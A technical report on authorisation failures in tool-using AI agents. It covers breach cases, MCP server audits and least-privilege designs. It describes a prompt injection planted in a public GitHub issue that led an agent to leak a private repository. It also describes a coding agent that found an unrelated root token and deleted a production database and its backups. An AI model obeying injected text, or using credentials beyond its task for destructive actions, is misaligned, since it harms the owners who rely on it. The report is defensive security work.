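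Accounts differ on how the attack began. *The Composio Breach* (Kapoor, 2026) traces it to an employee's stolen Gmail token, which let the attacker intercept sign-in links sent by email. Composio confirms that the attacker used employees' Gmail tokens to enter auxiliary systems, but says the attacker first got in through the monitoring tool. Limiting that tool's permissions would not have blocked access through Gmail, so Composio also recommended turning off email sign-in links for auxiliary systems.

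It is also unclear whether the attacker manipulated a language model. Composio reported that the attacker "abused the tool", which could mean feeding it misleading text or exploiting an ordinary software flaw. Composio also believed that the attacker's methods included attack patterns generated by a language model, but this doesn't show whether the attacker manipulated one.

Composio has since changed its design. Its *Two questions every security review asks us* describes a policy check on every tool call, API keys limited to one project, and a separate container for each execution. The policy check covers only calls that pass through Composio, so an attacker with a copied GitHub token can bypass it by using the token directly at GitHub. Protecting stored tokens therefore matters more against this kind of theft.

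### GitHub's agent and the private repository

GitHub Agentic Workflows lets developers write plain-language instructions for an agent that performs tasks in a code repository. The agent can read issues, which are bug reports or change requests. Strangers can post issues on a public repository.

SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) describes a July 2026 demonstration by researchers at Noma Security, who hid instructions in an issue on a public GitHub repository. The instructions led an AI agent to read a private repository and publish its contents in a public comment. The researchers did not need to steal a credential, because the agent already had the access they wanted. No company lost data in the demonstration.

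According to *GitInject* (2026), a study of prompt injection in automated software pipelines, the agent inherits the privileges of the workflow it runs in. These include a repository token and the ability to post comments and run commands. Because the agent also reads text from people who lack those privileges, they can trick it into using them on their behalf (the "confused deputy" problem).

Limiting the agent's token to the public repository would have prevented the leak, because the agent could not have read any private data. If the task required private data, the system could have held the agent's public comments for review once it had read that data. Checking the agent's identity again would not have helped, because the requests really did come from the agent.

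SiliconANGLE calls the flaw a critical vulnerability, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) calls the workflow misconfigured. Both descriptions can be right. The agent followed a stranger's instructions, but it could leak private code only because someone had given it access to that code. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that GitHub had not documented the problem and that Noma says the flaw has no code fix. If there is no code fix, owners have to limit the damage through the agent's permissions, which they can do only if they know about the risk.

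Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner had already used this method in May 2025, when they used a malicious public issue to make an agent reveal private information through GitHub's own MCP server. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison attributes the problem to the agent having three properties at once, a combination that Meta's Rule of Two forbids. Agentic Workflows combined the same three properties in an agent that can start automatically when someone posts an issue.

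### PocketOS, where there was no attacker

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS. One command removed the database and its volume-level backups in nine seconds, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*.

The agent was working in a staging environment, which developers use for testing, when it found that some credentials did not match. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. To do this, it searched the company's code and found an API token in a file unrelated to its task, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

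Hackread describes the credential as a root token, one with very broad access. VPN Central's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds* reports that, according to PocketOS founder Jer Crane, someone had created the token for a routine purpose. The company had not realised that it also allowed this kind of deletion. Nobody had decided to let an agent testing software destroy production data. The agent was able to do so because it could read a file containing the token.

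Railway's founder said the request used a legacy endpoint, an older way of sending commands to the service, which Railway has since patched. Railway also recovered the data, although the disruption reportedly lasted 30 hours. Limiting the token to its original purpose would have prevented the deletion, as would keeping production credentials out of files the agent could read. With backups stored under a separate credential, PocketOS would still have lost the database but could have restored it sooner.

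TechYes' *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database* (2026) advises caution because part of the public account comes from the agent's own explanation of what it did. A language model can give a convincing but false account of why it acted. This uncertainty applies mainly to the agent's reasons. The deletion succeeded, so the agent's credential must have allowed it to delete production data.

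### Standing permission or cached authorisation

| Case | First component compromised | Access used | How long it worked | Model's part | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | Salesloft's GitHub account | Customers' Salesforce and email tokens | At least 10 days, until revocation on 20 August | None | Standing permission |
| Vercel | Context.ai's systems | An employee's Google Workspace token | Possibly several weeks | None in the use of the token | Standing permission; later steps unclear |
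| Composio | Monitoring tool, by Composio's account | GitHub connections and probably API keys | About eight hours for GitHub; possibly two days for keys | Unclear | Standing access to stored credentials; earlier steps unclear |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | None; researchers manipulated the agent | The agent's access to a private repository | For as long as the workflow had that access | Followed a stranger's instructions | Standing permission |
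| PocketOS | None; no attacker | A broad Railway token | One command, nine seconds | Chose the deletion | Standing permission |

Whether a breach spread through cached authorisation or standing access depends on whether a fresh check would have refused the harmful request. In the Drift breach, Salesforce could check a stolen token on every request and still accept it, because nobody had revoked it. The tokens stopped working for the attacker after Salesloft and Salesforce revoked them, so there is no sign that an old "allow" decision kept them working. A stricter policy could have blocked them for coming from the wrong address, as Okta's did, but that would have required a new rule.

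The Vercel case is harder to classify. The attacker benefited from the employee's earlier consent without anyone asking the employee again, and in that broad sense every long-lived token is a cached decision. Under the narrower definition used here, the permission the employee granted was still in force, so a fresh check would have allowed the request. Vega describes the attacker's next move as an escalation into Vercel's environments, but that description doesn't show whether any internal system reused an outdated decision.

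Composio's repair system accepted actions that began with a compromised monitoring tool. It may have given the tool permanent access or stored an approval meant for another caller. To tell which, an investigator would need to know when the system made each decision, for which caller, and under what policy. Companies have little reason to publish these records, since customers mainly need to know which credentials to replace.

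The five cases include no clear example of cached authorisation, but this does not show that it is rare or harmless. Huang and colleagues found insecure authorisation in nearly half of the tool servers they measured, and an attacker could exploit such a server without the victim publicly describing the fault. The cases give stronger evidence about standing permissions, because the stolen data and the deleted database show what the credentials allowed.

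### Compromises that stay out of public view

Companies usually publish a breach report because they have lost data or need customers to replace credentials. If an attacker takes over a plugin that has no useful access, the company may remove it without telling anyone. The public cases are therefore a biased sample. They show how a compromise can spread, but not what share of compromises do.

The same bias affects judgements about controls, because a successful control often leaves no public incident to study, while a failure may appear in several companies' reports. Okta's blocked attack became public partly because the company looked for signs of the Drift theft and chose to publish the result. Okta later reported that attackers had stolen tokens from Gainsight, another application connected to Salesforce, starting in late October 2025, and that it had again escaped harm. Okta's *First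 Drift, now Gainsight* attributes this to the company's own controls. Two successes at one security company support restricting where tokens can be used, but they don't show how often the restriction would protect a company with less time to maintain it.

Security demonstrations have a related problem, because researchers tend to publish the attacks that succeed. Noma's test shows that a GitHub agent with access to private code could leak it. To estimate how often such agents would leak code, researchers would need to make many attempts against different workflows and report the failures too.

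## Finding cached authorisation in tool servers

Public breach reports rarely show whether a server reused an old authorisation decision, so anyone securing an agent has to look for cached authorisation in the tool servers. An auditor can read a server's code, or send the server requests from two accounts and compare the results. In March 2026, Huang and colleagues used a program to analyse the code of thousands of publicly available MCP servers.

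### Three patterns of authorisation

Besides servers that share one stored decision among all callers and the smaller number that tie it to one caller, the researchers found servers that carry out any tool call without a check. This simplified code compares a shared result with a check for each caller:

```python
def read_shared(request):
    if server.approved is None:
        server.approved = ask_user()
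    if not server.approved:
        raise Forbidden
    return storage.read(request.path)

def read_per_caller(request):
    user = verify_token(request.token)
    if not policy.allows(user, "read", request.path):
        raise Forbidden
    return storage.read(request.path)
```

`read_shared` stores the result of a permission check and uses it for every caller on the server. If the bookkeeper approves access at nine, a stranger's script that calls the function at ten gets the file, because the code never checks who sent the request. Someone skimming the code could easily think it was safe because it contains a permission check. `read_per_caller` takes the user's identity from a verified token and checks the policy for that user and that file.

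Huang and colleagues call the fault in `read_shared` "caller identity confusion". The server applies one caller's authorisation to another because it doesn't distinguish between them, which makes it a confused deputy.

In their threat model, meaning their assumptions about the attack, a legitimate user has already authorised the server. The attacker can send it tool calls over a network, but does not control it and holds no credential. This differs from the Drift breach, where the attacker had stolen genuine tokens, and from prompt injection, where the harmful request comes from the legitimate client. A server that correctly identifies its caller may therefore still carry out an injected request.

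The paper describes several servers with these weaknesses. One ran Git commands for any caller without checking who it was. Git's settings can name other programs to run, so a caller could use the server to run almost anything. Others let any caller control a browser or move the mouse. Only the servers for Slack and for Amazon's cloud billing data reused a decision, by logging in once with powerful credentials and using that login for every call.

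### How MCPAuthChecker works

Huang and colleagues built MCPAuthChecker to find these faults automatically. It analyses each tool separately, and an auditor can follow much the same procedure by hand.

MCPAuthChecker first finds where a tool call begins to execute. Many programs start at one fixed function, but developers connect tools to an MCP server in different ways. Some write a marker such as `@mcp.tool` above a function, while others build the list of tools when the server runs. MCPAuthChecker recognises seven such patterns using CodeQL, a system for searching the structure of a program's code.

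From there, it follows each chain of function calls to its end and tracks where the caller's arguments go. It looks along these paths for sensitive operations, such as running a system command, opening a file, contacting an outside service or controlling a device. A sensitive operation may be several calls away from the tool's own function, so reading only that function can miss it.

MCPAuthChecker then looks for an authorisation check on the path between the tool call and the sensitive operation. A check elsewhere in the server doesn't protect that path. It also records what kind of credential the check uses, whether the check runs once at start-up or at every call, and whether its result depends on the caller. Someone doing this by hand can search for every place where the code reads a stored approval or token, and work out who could have put it there.

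Code alone doesn't always show whether a tool works under existing authorisation, because a stored approval may come from an earlier caller. In unclear cases, MCPAuthChecker runs the server and calls the tool. If the call succeeds without a login prompt or a refusal, the program classifies the tool as working under the existing authorisation.

This live test has a weakness, because a well-designed server may also let the same user make a second call without another prompt. To demonstrate caller identity confusion, a tester has to show that a different caller benefits from the first caller's approval, but Huang and colleagues do not describe using two separate identities.

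### How accurate the program is

The researchers tested MCPAuthChecker on a random sample of 100 projects, half in Python and half in JavaScript or TypeScript. Recall is the share of real cases the program found, and the false-positive rate is how often it reported a case that wasn't there.

| Task | Python: recall | Python: false positives | JavaScript/TypeScript: recall | JavaScript/TypeScript: false positives |
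|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tools | 94.08% | 7.40% | 100% | 8.04% |
| Detecting authorisation | 92.30% | 4.20% | 90.10% | 4.80% |
| Detecting sensitive operations | 94% | 9% | 96% | 8% |

The Python figures for finding tools are slightly inconsistent. There were 321 real tools, and the program listed 338. If it found 94.08% of the real ones, about 36 of its listings must have been wrong, which is 10.7% rather than the reported 7.4%. The difference is too small to change the overall result.

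The errors in detecting authorisation matter more. The program missed between 8% and 10% of real checks, if recall here means the share it found. Each missed check can make a protected tool look unprotected, so some servers in the "no check" group may have been safer than the results suggest. The accuracy figures also don't show how well the program distinguished stored decisions from fresh ones, which matters most for cached authorisation.

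### Testing the 46.4% figure

The headline figure of 46.4% represents 2,846 servers with insecure authorisation. Huang and colleagues also divide the servers by type of fault. Adding up the categories in their results gives these totals:

| Label | Meaning | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | A correct check at each call | 2,554 |
| AuthNone | No check | 1,279 |
| AuthCache | One check, with the result stored and reused | 242 |
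| AuthRuntime | A check while the server runs, but one that relies on stored memory or covers only some calls | 1,639 |
| All labels | | 5,714 |

The three insecure groups add up to 3,160, which is 314 more than the headline number. The total of 5,714 is also 423 short of the 6,137 servers in the study. Huang and colleagues do not explain either difference, but their percentages suggest a reason.

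The 1,712 secure developer tools, for example, are 48.0% of their category, which implies about 3,567 servers. But the labels in the category add up to 3,758, so some servers seem to have more than one label, perhaps because one of their tools has no check and another has a partial one. The same calculation for the whole table gives about 5,400 separate servers. Subtracting the 2,554 secure ones leaves 2,846, which matches the headline number.

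The count of 2,846 insecure servers is probably right, but the percentage depends on how the roughly 737 unlabelled servers are treated. In the 46.4% figure, they are all counted as secure. The insecure share would be 52.7% if they were left out and 58.4% if they were all counted as insecure.

Developer tools are about as insecure as servers overall when both percentages are calculated the same way. Huang and colleagues describe developer tools as particularly concerning because 52% of them are insecure, but that figure excludes unlabelled servers, while the 46.4% for all servers includes them.

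The results offer much less support for the claim that cached authorisation is widespread. Only 242 servers, about 4% of the total, have the AuthCache label. Some AuthRuntime servers also rely on a decision held in memory, which is also cached authorisation, but that label includes servers whose checks are merely incomplete. Even if every AuthRuntime server reused old decisions, at most 1,881 servers would use cached authorisation, or about 35% of those with labels. The researchers' own numbers therefore don't support their statement that "most MCP servers rely on persistent authorization states". Missing checks and partial checks are both much more common than clear cases of caching.

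An insecure label also doesn't mean that an attacker could do serious damage. Of the 66 labelled servers with more than 1,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity, about 43 were labelled insecure. Separately, the researchers examined 87 popular MCP-related projects and found eight with authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands remotely. Two of those problems were already publicly known, and one project had fixed its fault in its latest release. The two samples may not contain the same projects, and remote commands are only one kind of harm, but the difference in rates suggests that many of the insecure labels point to less serious faults.

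### Local servers with one user

Caller identity confusion requires more than one caller, and some local servers have only one. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a client can exchange text directly with a local server through standard input and output (stdio). Other programs have no connection to that server, so it can reasonably rely on the operating system to keep them out. MCP's authorisation rules exempt these servers, and requiring a token from the only program that can make a request would add little protection.

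The study may still have counted such servers as insecure. Huang and colleagues tested local and remote servers through a proxy, mcp-remote, which gives both the same interface. A successful call through the proxy shows what could happen if someone connected the server to a network, but not that anyone had done so. The researchers took the code from public repositories and did not test servers that companies were running. Their results also don't separate local servers from remote ones.

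A local server that only its own client can contact should not count as a case of caller identity confusion, even if it has far more access than it needs. It should count if another program can contact it. Some local servers accept web requests on the user's machine, so any other program there may be able to contact them.

A malicious web page may also be able to contact local servers through DNS rebinding. The attacker changes where the page's web address leads, so that the user's browser sends the page's requests to the local server. Browsers attach an Origin header that names the website a request came from, and Model Context Protocol (2026) requires servers that communicate over HTTP to check it. But programs other than browsers can put any value in that header. The Model Context Protocol security guide therefore recommends that local servers use stdio, require a token, or use a connection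 that other programs cannot open.

### What the current MCP rules require

For remote servers that use MCP's authorisation rules, an auditor can turn the main requirements into tests.

| Subject | Rule | Result to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The server must confirm that each token is valid and meant for that server | A request with no token, an expired token or another server's token gets error 401 |
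| Stored state | Holding the identifier of a saved cart or task does not prove who the caller is | One user's identifier fails when another user sends it |
| Outside services | The server must use a separate token for an outside service | The token it sends on differs from the one it received |
| Consent | A proxy with one fixed identity at an outside service must get consent for each newly registered client | A new client triggers a new consent page, even in a browser that holds an old consent cookie |

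The consent page must show the client's name, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the login result. A page that shows only "Allow access?" fails because the user cannot tell which program will get access.

In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) replaced sessions, which linked a series of requests from one client, with handles such as a shopping cart's identifier. It also removed the `initialize` exchange that opened a connection (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) proposed that the model pass each handle back in later calls. Because the model can read the handle, the handle may also end up in logs or in text that an attacker can see. The Agentic AI Foundation warns that a handle with unlimited power would only move the risk from one layer to another.

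Descope, an identity-software company, notes that the advice to tie each handle to a verified user is almost the same as the earlier advice for sessions. If Bob sends Alice's handle, the server looks for it among Bob's records and finds nothing.

The change also makes Huang and colleagues' proposed solution out of date. Their sample code creates a session during `initialize`, ties it to the caller and checks for it at every later call. Servers that follow the new revision no longer have this step. The sample also identifies the caller by comparing a stored client name with one in the request. Nothing in the code verifies that name, so an attacker who knew it could send it. A server can avoid both problems by verifying the token in each request and deciding what the user may do.

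A server can follow the token rules and still make this decision badly. The Model Context Protocol security rules require servers to keep data from unauthorised parties, but each developer has to define who is authorised.

### Who should prevent these faults

Huang and colleagues attribute caller identity confusion to the developers of individual servers, not to a flaw in the MCP standard. But they contrast MCP with Android, where the operating system enforces permissions uniformly for every app. MCP has no such central system, so thousands of developers must each write their own checks.

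In 2026, the security company OX Security criticised the protocol's designers more strongly, over a different weakness. MCP's official software libraries start a local server by running a command from the application's settings. If an application lets an outsider supply that command, the outsider can run any program on the machine. This weakness raises the same question of whether the standard or the developer should prevent unsafe use, although it is not cached authorisation because it involves no earlier decision.

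OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that its researchers ran commands on six live company platforms. They also got a harmless test version of a malicious server accepted by 9 of the 11 MCP directories they tried. OX, which sells products that detect the problem, estimates that up to 200,000 servers are vulnerable. The results on the six platforms are much stronger evidence than this estimate.

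OX asked Anthropic, which created MCP, to change the official libraries, and Anthropic declined. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that Anthropic did not consider the behaviour a valid vulnerability because "it requires explicit user permission for the file change". Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio connections and to emphasise that developers are responsible for securing their code.

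Other companies gave similar answers. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, LangChain, which makes a framework for building agents, said application developers must check any input from untrusted sources. The makers of FastMCP, a library for writing MCP servers, replied that stdio is designed to start another program.

Anthropic's reply is reasonable for an application that shows its user the command and waits for approval. It works less well for GPT Researcher, a research agent whose interface let users enter the command for a server. According to ITPro, the command ran on the machine hosting GPT Researcher even when the supposed MCP server failed to start. A user could therefore authorise a command on someone else's machine.

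OX wanted the libraries to run only commands that are on an approved list or declared in advance in a manifest, a file that describes the server. That could protect many applications at once, including those whose developers know little about security. But a list that covers only program names is not enough. In one of OX's own cases, an attacker could get round such a list by giving an approved program different instructions.

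The designers of a library could make it refuse unsafe commands and require a verified user before it runs a tool, so developers get these protections by default. But the designers cannot know whether Bob is allowed to read Alice's invoices, so each server's developer, or the company using the server, must supply that rule.

### A test with two accounts

An auditor can test a remote server for cached authorisation without reading its code. The test requires two accounts (Alice and Bob), a harmless file, and a policy that lets only Alice read the file. It should run on a separate copy of the server, with no real company data.

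The tester should send requests directly from a script rather than through an agent, because the agent's language model might not call the tool, and the tester could mistake that for the server rejecting the request. Before starting, the tester should confirm that a request without a token returns error 401 and that Bob can read one of his own files. Otherwise, a broken login for Bob could look like a successful security check.

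1. Restart the server. Before Alice uses it, send Bob's request for her file.
2. Log in as Alice, complete any consent screen and read the file.
3. Send Bob's request again, without changing his permissions.
4. Withdraw Alice's permission to read the file, but leave her login token valid. Repeat her request every five seconds until the server refuses it.

Bob needs to try to read the file both before and after Alice logs in. If he succeeds both times, his access doesn't depend on Alice's approval, which suggests that the server is missing a check. If he succeeds only after she logs in, the server has probably reused a decision it stored for her.

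| Bob before Alice logs in | Bob after Alice logs in | Alice after losing permission | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | The server has no effective check and uses its own standing access |
| Refused | Allowed | Usually allowed for a time | One stored decision serves every caller |
| Refused | Refused | Allowed for a time | The server separates callers but reuses Alice's old decision |
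| Refused | Refused | Refused at once | The server checks the caller and the current permission |

The last step also measures the stale window. If Alice loses permission at noon, and her last successful request comes at 12:04:55 and her first refusal at 12:05:00, the window lasted about five minutes. A server that recognises her token but refuses the action should return error 403. A server may respond quickly to a lost permission but slowly to a revoked token, or the reverse, so the tester can then repeat the step by revoking the token itself. This should produce error 401.

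A tester can mistake a cached copy of the file for a cached authorisation decision. Since the July 2026 revision, some MCP results have specified how long clients may reuse them and whether programs shared by several users may store them. To tell a cached copy from a cached decision, the tester can change the file's contents after withdrawing Alice's permission. If she receives the new text, the server has fetched the file again under a permission she no longer has. If she receives the old text, she may only be seeing a stored copy, which can still be a leak, particularly if Bob receives it.

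One refusal may not be enough to show that access has ended. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), the new revision makes it easier to run several copies of a server and spread requests among them. After Alice loses permission, one copy may refuse her requests while another still holds an old "allow". The tester should therefore keep sending requests after the first refusal and make sure they reach every copy.

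For tools that change data, the tester also has to check the data itself. GPT Researcher returned an error and ran the command anyway, so an error message does not prove that nothing happened. If Bob tries to edit Alice's file, the tester should open the file afterwards to see whether it has changed.

The test covers only the tool the tester calls. The overlapping labels in the study by Huang and colleagues suggest that a server can protect one tool and leave another open, so an auditor should repeat the test for every tool that can read private data or make changes. This includes tools missing from the list the server gives Bob, because he may still be able to call them by name.

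## Cutting permissions down to the task

A tool server can pass the two-account test and still expose a company to large losses, because even a fresh permission check approves anything a broad policy allows. The remedy is to replace standing permissions with ones that cover only the current task and expire when it ends.

The survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies least privilege at five levels: which tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, which arguments the agent may pass, how much data returns to the model, and how much authority a sub-agent receives. Developers who only shorten the list of tools leave the other four levels unchanged.

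Models don't reliably choose the narrower tool themselves. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which six chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. Training can improve this. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model on 1,500 tasks to avoid using authority a task didn't require. On 500 new tasks, it safely completed 98.48% of attempts, compared with 64.36% for the original model. The trained model's result comes from one selected training run, and Tu and Tu conclude that such training doesn't replace permission gates.

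### Replacing a standing permission

Suppose a company's agents share one key to its contract store, email and payment system. An administrator can replace that key in five steps.

The first step is to give each agent its own identity. The administrator can then withdraw one agent's access without stopping the others, and can see in the logs which agent made each request. The drawback is having more accounts to create, review and delete. This step alone doesn't remove any permissions, so an attacker who takes over an agent can still do everything that agent could do before.

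The next step is to split any tool that both reads and changes data. A tool for reading contracts, for example, should not be able to edit them. The two tools also need different credentials, because an attacker who takes over a tool server can use its key without going through the tool's code. Splitting tools gives developers more to maintain and the model more to choose from, and an agent that can only read may still leak what it reads.

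The next step is to limit the objects and argument values that each tool accepts. A payment tool might accept only one invoice number, one bank account and an amount up to $1,200. A program outside the model has to enforce these limits, because a model may not follow a rule in its instructions. Someone has to work out the correct values first, and legitimate requests outside them will fail. An attacker can still do harm within the limits, for example by sending a payment to the wrong supplier on an approved list.

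The next step is to replace the long-lived key with tokens that cover one task and expire within minutes. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies settled for permissions by job role because nobody could set up an employee's access afresh for every task. An agent's task arrives as text that a program can read, so the program can work out the permissions when it assigns the work. Credentials the task doesn't need are never created, so nobody can misuse them, however capable the agent becomes. This protection fails if the agent can find another credential, as the PocketOS agent did in an unrelated file. Short-lived tokens also make every task depend on the server that issues them, and an attacker who acts while the task is running can still use the current token.

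Finally, a credential broker can keep secrets away from the model. This program stores credentials and adds the right one to a request after the model has chosen the action. The model sees only a label such as `supplier-portal`, so a prompt injection cannot make it reveal the password. In *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, Trend Micro describes a similar arrangement, in which the client refers to an OAuth token in a secure vault. Trend Micro expects this to reduce exposure and make requests easier to trace.

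A broker is another service to run, and it gathers many credentials in one place, as Composio did before its breach. An attacker can also use a credential through the broker without seeing it, because the broker will attach it to malicious requests unless it checks what each request does.

Many tool servers aren't set up to use short-lived tokens. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that some services behind MCP servers don't support OAuth, so the servers ask users for long-term API keys. Astrix, which sells protection for the credentials that programs use, examined more than 5,200 open-source MCP servers and found that 88% required credentials, 53% relied on static secrets such as API keys, and 8.5% used OAuth (Skverer, 2025, *State of MCP Server Security 2025*). It also found that 79% of the API keys reached the server through environment variables,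 which an agent that can run commands may be able to read.

These October 2025 figures come from a vendor and describe public code rather than the servers that companies run. If a service accepts only a static key, an administrator can still create a separate account with few rights on that service and keep the account's key in a broker.

### A token before and after narrowing

OAuth has standard extensions for narrowing a token. In a token exchange, a program sends its current token to the authorisation server and requests a different one. The server checks whether the program may act for the user, then issues a new token with its own scope, recipient and expiry time.

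Audience restriction, which MCP already requires, limits a token to the service it was issued for. A token can also be bound to its holder, so that it works only when the holder proves its identity with a particular private key. A thief who copies only the token cannot use it.

The table shows a simplified token for the purchasing agent before and after an exchange, when the agent's task is to pay one invoice. The usual field names are in brackets.

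| Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| User (`sub`) | Bookkeeper | Bookkeeper |
| Program acting for the user (`act`) | Not recorded | Purchasing agent |
| Audience (`aud`) | Contracts, email and payments | Payments |
| Permission | Edit contracts, send email, approve payments | Approve invoice 0317, to one named account, up to $1,200 |
| Time until expiry (`exp`) | 8 hours | 5 minutes |
| Holder's key (`cnf`) | None | Fingerprint of the agent's key |

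An ordinary scope such as `payments:approve` has no field for an invoice number or an amount. Another OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a token carry those details in a structured form. These details protect the company only if the payment system enforces them. A system that checks only for permission to approve payments will ignore the $1,200 limit.

Binding a token to its holder helps most when the token leaks through a log or a support case, and less when an attacker takes over the machine that holds the private key. The Salesloft attacker, for example, was inside Drift's cloud environment and might have been able to take the keys as well as the tokens. The narrowed token could also be used more than once before it expires, so the payment system has to check whether the invoice has already been paid.

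Token exchange doesn't guarantee that the new token grants less access. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, points out that an exchanged token can record a chain of programs acting for one another, but the standard doesn't require the infrastructure to compute and enforce a smaller scope at each handover. An authorisation server could therefore record every step correctly and still pass on the user's full access.

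### Delegation that can only narrow

Agents often hand part of a job to a sub-agent, which may hand part of it to another. Muruaga's design gives each of them a scope with four parts: the resources it may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D), and the combinations of actions it must not perform (X). When one agent delegates to another, a program outside both agents combines the parent's scope with the scope of the sub-agent's role:

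S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The symbol ∩ means only what both scopes contain, while ∪ means everything in either. Suppose the parent may read invoices and contracts, and the sub-agent's role is to read invoices and approve payments. The sub-agent may then only read invoices, because the parent could not pass on a power to approve payments that it did not have. A sub-agent also inherits its parent's prohibitions in addition to its own, so if the parent must not read a confidential file and then send an external message, no sub-agent below it may do so either.

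The program can enforce such a prohibition only if it has a record of the session's earlier actions, and the rule works only for combinations that someone thought to list. Muruaga's design doesn't check every argument in detail, so an agent that is allowed to make payments could still pay the wrong account.

Each session also has limits on totals, such as the number of irreversible actions and the computing cost. A sub-agent's totals start from what its parent has already used. Muruaga's proof that possible damage cannot grow at a handover depends on this. In practice, sub-agents working at the same time should share one total, or ten of them could each use the whole allowance.

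A program can check most handovers without a language model. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, recommend checking that each action's permission is a subset of the delegating agent's permissions. They also recommend keeping the record where agents cannot modify it, so a compromised sub-agent cannot rewrite the limits it received.

### Three ways to write the permitted set

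Someone or something still has to decide what a task requires. An administrator can write the rules by hand, such as one that lets an email tool send only to company addresses. Other people can review these rules, and text in a malicious document cannot change them. But a single set of rules covering every task tends to be too broad for most tasks, and few companies could write a new set for each user request.

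*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) defines permissions over the things an application contains. A calendar, for example, can arrange its events in a hierarchy of year, month and day. Each permission allows an action on one part of the hierarchy and everything below it, so permission to read June 2026 covers every day in that month.

When the agent makes a call, a function written for the application determines which permissions the call needs. AC4A subtracts the permissions the user has granted from those needed, and allows the call only if nothing remains. If an agent tries to read events from 1 January to 15 February but has permission only for January, the first half of February remains, so AC4A blocks the call.

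In one demonstration, an agent with permission to read a calendar for June 2026 could not read July or add an event on 29 June. The same limits applied on the calendar's web page, where AC4A hid the forbidden parts before the agent saw them. Sharma and Grossman present case studies like this one but don't measure attack success or task completion.

AC4A depends on people writing the mappings between calls and permissions correctly and keeping them up to date. It cannot check them independently. On web pages, anything without a mapping stays visible. AC4A cannot yet express a simple condition such as "checkout under $200", except by treating it as a separate kind of resource. Permissions last until someone removes them, so an agent allowed to change one event on a given day could later use the same permission to delete another.

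*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) derives permissions from the user's request. A language model reads the request and the list of tools, then writes rules, such as one that allows Slack messages only to Alice. An ordinary program checks every tool call and blocks any that the rules don't allow.

An agent often learns what it needs only while it works, so Progent's language model can propose a new policy after a tool returns data. An attacker may have written that data. Progent therefore compares the current policy, P, with the proposed one, P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the new policy takes effect without approval only when:

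A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy update passes the test only if the new policy allows no call that the old one refused. Replacing one permitted recipient with another would fail, because it adds a recipient even though the number stays the same. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can be satisfied, compares the two policies. Updates that fail need approval, so an attacker who fools the language model can trigger a request for wider access but cannot widen it silently. In tests on AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks with malicious instructions planted in the data, only 6% of policy updates needed approval.

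| | Written by hand | AC4A | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the limits | An administrator's rules | The user's choices from an application's hierarchy | A language model's reading of the request |
| Main continuing work | Writing rules for new kinds of task | Maintaining a mapping for each application | Approving wider access |
| Likely mistake | Rules too broad for one task or too strict for an exception | A missing or outdated mapping | A misread or ambiguous request |

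A company can combine these methods. Progent supports fixed rules that the generated policy cannot override, so an administrator could forbid payments above a certain amount and let the language model choose narrower limits for each task.

### What the evaluations found

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, which covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, and on Agent Security Bench, which has ten kinds of agent. They used GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, and automatically approved every wider policy to imitate a careless user. Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run, so the result didn't depend on whether the attack would have caused the model to make that call. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a gateway with a strict list of permitted payees, using 20 pairs of tasks and attacks per condition.

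| Evaluation | Attack success without the control | Attack success with it | Effect on task completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% | Little change |
| Shi and colleagues, Agent Security Bench | 70.3% | 3.9% | Little change |
| Muruaga, data theft on AgentDojo | 75–100% | 0% | 8.6 and 13.9 points lower in two settings |
| *aiAuthZ*, AgentDojo banking | 0% | 0% | From 100% to 80% without an attack |

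The models and attacks differ between rows, so the rows can't be ranked against each other. In the *aiAuthZ* test, two 2026 models resisted the attack without any added control, so the gateway mainly made the agents less useful. One blocked payment to a new but legitimate payee caused the whole 20-point drop, which suggests the test contained very few distinct tasks. The gateway also blocked seven calls that the attacker had induced, so the models' resistance wasn't complete.

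Most of Progent's protection came from the policy it wrote before the agent had read any outside data. That policy alone reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%, and human review reduced it to zero. On Agent Security Bench, most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Hand-written rules blocked all of these attacks, but whoever wrote them had to know which tools to trust.

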